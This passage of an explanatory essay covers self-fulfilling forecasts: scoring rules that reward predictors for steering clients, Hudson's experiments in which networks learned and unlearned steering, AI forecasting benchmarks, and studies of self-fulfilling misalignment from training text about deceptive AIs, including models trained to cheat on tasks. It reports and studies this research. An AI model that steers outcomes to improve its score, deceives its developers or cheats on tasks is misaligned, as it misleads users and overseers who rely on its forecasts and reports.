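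Othman and Sandholm gave a numerical example of the problem in 2010. One action has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance, and the client takes whichever has the better forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the client takes the first action and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 20% for the first action, the client takes the second, which halves the chance of success but lowers the expected squared error to 0.19.

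Each way of repairing the score asks something more of the client:

- The client can reward the forecaster mainly for the result of the action, with a smaller reward for accuracy. This requires the client to say exactly how good each result is, and to know that the best action is better than the others by some minimum amount.
- The client can sometimes choose actions at random and give extra weight to forecasts for the rarely chosen ones. But few clients would commit themselves to trying a disastrous action, even rarely.
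- The client can estimate how uncertain the outcomes were and score only the remaining error. This needs repeated cases.

The last repair also works for ordinary public forecasts, provided that a correct one exists. Suppose the system publishes 0% for each of 100 similar but unconnected banks, and ten have runs. The average squared error is 0.10, but most of that is uncertainty about which banks would fail. The estimate of the squared gap between forecast and truth is

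(0.10 − 0)² − (0.10 × 0.90)/99 = 0.009.

For a system that publishes one third, the same estimate averages zero, the best possible expected result. The correct forecast now scores best, and the system can no longer improve its score by making runs rarer or more certain. This method requires many similar forecasts, which a navigation service makes but a pollster forecasting one presidential election does not.

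### Predictors that compete

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes asking two or more systems for conditional forecasts and scoring each by how much it beats the average of the others, so that the scores add up to zero. If one system steers the client towards an action whose outcome is easier to predict, the other systems can predict that outcome more easily too, so the first gains no advantage.

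In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose the client acts on the more favourable of two forecasts for each action. One system dishonestly reports 20% for the better action and the other honestly reports 50%. The client still takes the better action, so the dishonest report doesn't change the decision, but it gives that system an expected squared error of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for the honest one.

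Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the client takes the best action and all the systems honestly report the odds of that action's outcomes. Among rules that treat all outcomes, actions and systems alike, only zero-sum scoring can achieve this. It has an advantage over rewarding the systems for results, because the client doesn't have to specify how good each outcome is.

The proof assumes that every system knows the true probabilities, whereas real systems differ in what they know. The simplest versions also only loosely constrain forecasts for rejected actions, so those forecasts may be wrong. The list of actions has to be detailed, too. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes, so a forecast can still influence what the professor orders.

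Hudson also trained small neural networks in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight possible outcomes, designed to let them improve their scores by influencing the client's choice. With ordinary scoring, the networks became the most accurate about whichever action the client took. Their accuracy across all actions rose early but then fell sharply, and the client's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and the client's results both kept rising. In a second experiment, zero-sum training reduced steering in networks that had already learned it, and one version reduced it faster than simply removing the incentive did.

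These experiments show that training can instill steering in a network and largely remove it, but not whether steering would arise in a language model whose developers did not deliberately train it to steer. Hudson lists several ways it might. For example, a model could learn to search for high-scoring forecasts, or competing companies could keep whichever system scores best.

*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) develops a method to detect whether a system's predictions are changing the outcomes being predicted. An auditor would need to know this first, since a system can't influence events that don't respond to it. But a positive result would not distinguish a system that selects forecasts for their effects from one that honestly reports what it expects. To tell them apart, researchers could give a model a simulated public with a known reaction function, as in the bank example, and see whether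 it publishes one third or 0%.

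## AI forecasts in public use, and forecasts about AI

### How well AI systems forecast

By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast real events about as well as expert forecasters. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares AI programs, or bots, with ten professional forecasters on questions such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. It hides the professionals' answers so that the bots can't copy them. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals as a team beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points per question. In spring 2026, on 99 shared questions, they won by only 1.25 points. In the summer the gap fell to 0.26 points, which is far too small to distinguish from luck (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The best individual experts still have an edge. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

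A second benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters were ahead by 0.017 in average squared error and projected that AI systems would catch up in November. They did so by July, when the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time.

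The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so ForecastBench has to adjust statistically for the difficulty of newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with people who last took part two years ago. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus comparison, where people and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

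Another criticism concerns the ForecastBench questions that come from prediction markets, where entrants receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 entrants scored worse than this price and that none beat it by a statistically significant margin. The superforecasters didn't either, so this doesn't count against parity, but it does suggest that some AI forecasts add little to the market price.

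AI forecasts reach the public through open tournaments, companies that sell answers to individual customers, and trading. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville 2026) reported in August that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander 2026), one founder says an AI system turned $35 into $2 million on the exchange Kalshi in seven months, and another describes beating the stock market by 25%. These are the founders' own accounts, and people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. Any system that trades on a large scale also reveals its forecast indirectly, because its trades move a price that other people read.

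### The 1954 conditions

The tournaments mostly measure accuracy on events that the forecasts hardly affect. Tesla will deliver the same number of vehicles whatever a bot predicts, so a correct forecast stays correct when it is published. A high score therefore doesn't show that a system could publish a correct forecast of a bank run or a crop price when people will act on it.

The tournaments also don't measure how people react to forecasts. Their organisers score forecasts against outcomes, but don't show different forecasts to different readers and compare what the readers do. The poll experiments described earlier are a rough guide, but people may trust an AI system more or less than they trust a poll.

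The 1954 proofs require bounded outcomes and a continuous reaction. The reaction is less likely to be continuous if people ask an AI system what to do instead of what will happen. The 1,000 growers in the earlier example had slightly different thresholds for planting wheat. But if they all ask the same system whether to plant wheat or barley, and it applies one threshold to everyone, they switch crops together.

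Suppose each grower can produce a tenth of a unit of wheat, wheat sells for 100 − Q, where Q is the total crop, and barley earns as much as wheat would at a price of 40. If the system recommends wheat to everyone, they grow 100 units and the price falls to zero. If it recommends barley to everyone, a grower who planted wheat instead could sell it at a price of almost 100. Either recommendation is bad because everyone follows it.

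The system can avoid this by recommending wheat to 600 growers and barley to the other 400. The wheat price is then 40, and nobody would have done better with the other crop. A chatbot can give each user different advice, which a newspaper can't easily do. Its developer would have to know how many growers are asking and how many will follow the advice.

An AI developer is better placed than a pollster to learn how people react to its forecasts. It can count its users, and it could estimate their reaction by randomly varying the forecasts they see, although deliberately giving some users worse answers would be hard to justify. However, it usually doesn't see what users do after reading an answer, and it can't assume they will trust the next version of the system to the same degree.

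### One model and many separate answers

A chatbot answers each user separately, but if many users receive the same forecast and act on it, the answers together have the effect of a public forecast. For example, the price of a crop depends on what growers plant. If growers act on a price forecast of 40, the effect on the price is the same whether they all read the forecast in a newspaper or each got it from a chatbot.

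A warning in a newspaper and the same warning from a chatbot can have different effects when people care about what others have heard. A depositor who reads in a newspaper that a bank is in trouble knows that other depositors have read it too, and that alone is a reason to withdraw money quickly. Someone who hears the same thing from a chatbot may not realise that thousands of others have asked. The chatbot's answers might therefore cause a slower run than a headline would, at least until depositors realise that they are all consulting the same system.

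In the crop market, the correct forecast depends on how many growers use the system, just as it depended earlier on how much they believed the forecaster. If a quarter of them base their plans on its forecast and the rest still expect a price of 50, the correct forecast is 31.8.

Rival systems make this harder. Suppose four companies each serve a quarter of the growers, and each assumes that all other growers still expect a price of 50. All four companies forecast 31.8, every grower plans on that price, and the actual price is 52.3. Each company knows the market and its own share of it exactly, but its forecast is more than 20 too low because it didn't account for the other companies issuing the same forecast.

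Systems from different companies sometimes agree closely. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four leading models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament and place virtual bets. They report that the models differed in calibration and decision quality even when their predictions agreed. One developer in the Metaculus tournament included Grok in a group of models because its forecasts were less correlated with the others'. Growers who consult similar models will tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors won't cancel out as in Muth's argument.

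### Predictions about AI in its training text

AI systems can also be the audience for forecasts. In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict a huge amount of text, including science fiction about murderous machines and researchers' warnings that AI systems will deceive their makers. In post-training, they train the model to act as a helpful assistant.

In March 2025 Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that such text might help to make its own predictions true. If a model has learned from its training text that AIs deceive people, and a developer then tells it that it is an AI, it may deceive people too. This is called self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned system is one that acts against what its developers intend.

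A language model can fulfil a prediction about AI by imitating training text that contains it. It doesn't need a motive like that of Merton's depositors, who acted on a rumour because they stood to lose their savings. Buck might not have called such predictions reflexive, since a model may have no beliefs, but they meet Kopec's weaker definition if the text makes the predicted behaviour more likely.

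In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training language models on different amounts and kinds of text about AI. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and each was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For one model, the researchers filtered out most text about AI. For others, they added millions of computer-written articles, stories and lecture transcripts in which AIs behaved either badly or well. These documents made up about 1% of the text when added throughout pretraining. In other versions, the researchers added a much smaller amount at the very end.

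The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The researchers took 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the added documents described situations similar to those in these questions. The other questions came from a textbook, and no added documents matched them.

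The table shows how often each model chose the bad option on the first set of questions. The researchers told the models that they were AIs, before and after post-training.

| Text about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 41% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad behaviour added at the end | 74% | 48% |
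| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 12% |
| Good behaviour added at the end | 1% | 14% |

Before post-training, the models' behaviour shifted towards the behaviour in the added text. The examples of good behaviour had the clearest effect, and also reduced bad choices on the textbook questions from 40% to 6%. Adding examples of bad behaviour throughout had no effect on the textbook questions, but adding them at the end raised the rate of bad choices to 68%.

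The smaller differences are harder to interpret. A model that guessed at random would choose the bad option half the time. So would one that always picked the first option, because the researchers asked every question in both orders. The model trained on ordinary web text was the most influenced by the order of the options, so its 45% may partly reflect guessing. The rise from 45% to 51% could just mean that the second model was even closer to guessing, but guessing can't explain figures of 74% or 1%.

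After post-training, the model trained on text about bad behaviour throughout pretraining chose the bad option less often than the model trained on ordinary text (27% of the time against 41%), so the extra text was self-defeating by the end. Tice and colleagues suggest that familiarity with bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. But when they added the same kind of text at the end of pretraining, the finished model chose the bad option 48% of the time, more often than the model trained on ordinary text. They were able to train each model only once, so that seven-point difference may be due to chance.

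OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a March 2026 test of the same documents on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on as many about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then received training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. More realistic tests, including conversations and programming tasks with an incentive to cheat, showed no consistent difference between the versions trained on good and bad documents. The version trained on documents about badly behaved AIs even did better on one test of concern for human well-being. OpenAI notes that there may have been too few documents, or that they may have come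 too late in training.

The strongest public reply to the hypothesis came before either experiment, from AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems escape human control. Some readers had objected that publishing the scenario could help cause what it described. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argued that post-training shapes a model's behaviour much more than pretraining does. It cited an Anthropic experiment in which training a model on fake documents about Claude cheating on tasks made the model more likely to cheat, but most of the effect disappeared after ordinary post-training.

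The group also called anything it wrote "a drop in the ocean", and the amount of text added in the later experiment supports this. It came to about 5.5 billion tokens, equal to about 400,000 essays of 10,000 words (about 13,000 tokens) each. The group allowed one exception, which was that a future model might identify with the AI in its scenario if the scenario proved unusually accurate.

The results from Tice and colleagues are partly evidence against this reply, because the benefit of training on text about good behaviour persisted after post-training, but OpenAI's results support it. Together, these results show that training on text about AI can change a model's answers to questions that closely resemble the text. They give little reason to think that internet discussion is making today's systems dangerous. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner also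 describes the problem as still "pretty hypothetical".

The problem might become more serious as models improve. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Evan Hubinger's concern that models may start to see themselves as superhuman AIs, which the training text describes much more negatively than ordinary assistants. Neither experiment tested whether this happens.

Developers can remove a warning from a model's training text without stopping people from reading it, a remedy that Merton's bank lacked. They can also add predictions that they want to come true. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes adding first-person reflections on an assistant's intended values to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding good examples worked better than removing text about AI, but it lowered the finished models' scores on tests of general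 ability by an average of two to four points.

### Forecasts of AI progress and danger

Forecasts about AI also influence the people who build, fund and regulate it. One worry is that a forecast of rapid progress speeds up a race. A company that expects its rivals to have powerful AI in three years may spend more and test less to keep up, which makes it a tracker in the terms used earlier.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, has suggested *Situational Awareness* as an example of a self-fulfilling forecast. In this 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted human-level AI by about 2027 and urged the United States to stay ahead of China. Warnings can also help bring about what they warn against. Eliezer Yudkowsky had spent years warning that human-level AI could kill everyone when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate its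 arrival and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

Altman knows how OpenAI began, so the remark is good evidence that warnings influenced one company. It doesn't show how much later powerful AI would have arrived without the warnings. Cheaper computing and the prospect of profit would have drawn other people into the field.

Checking a forecast's accuracy can't settle this either. Suppose powerful AI would arrive in 2040 if nobody forecast it, and arrives one year sooner for every two years that a published forecast falls before 2040. A forecast of 2030 then brings its arrival forward to 2035. Critics may dismiss the forecast as hype because it was five years too early, but it also made AI arrive five years sooner.

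Others publish forecasts of danger as warnings, hoping that people will prevent what they predict. The AI Futures Project believes that the good its scenario does by getting people to think about the future of AI outweighs any harm it could do as training text for AI models. It also doubts that anyone could get the whole world to stop discussing the danger. To work, a warning needs to persuade people that disaster is possible but avoidable. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, presumably because people who hold it see no point in trying to prevent disaster.

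The same forecast can speed up the race to build AI and prompt precautions against its risks. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if nobody publishes a forecast, and that publishing one would raise it to 30% by making developers hurry. If the forecast also led governments and companies to take precautions that halved the risk, the chance would fall to 15%, so publishing would reduce the risk overall. Precautions that removed only a quarter of the risk would leave it at 22.5%, which is higher than without the forecast. Nobody has reliable figures for either effect, and the sizes of both probably depend on whether investors or regulators take the forecast more seriously.

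A forecaster can try to warn of the danger while causing less haste, for instance by describing it in detail without giving a date. But governments need some idea of the date to decide how quickly to act, and companies will make their own estimates if nobody publishes one.
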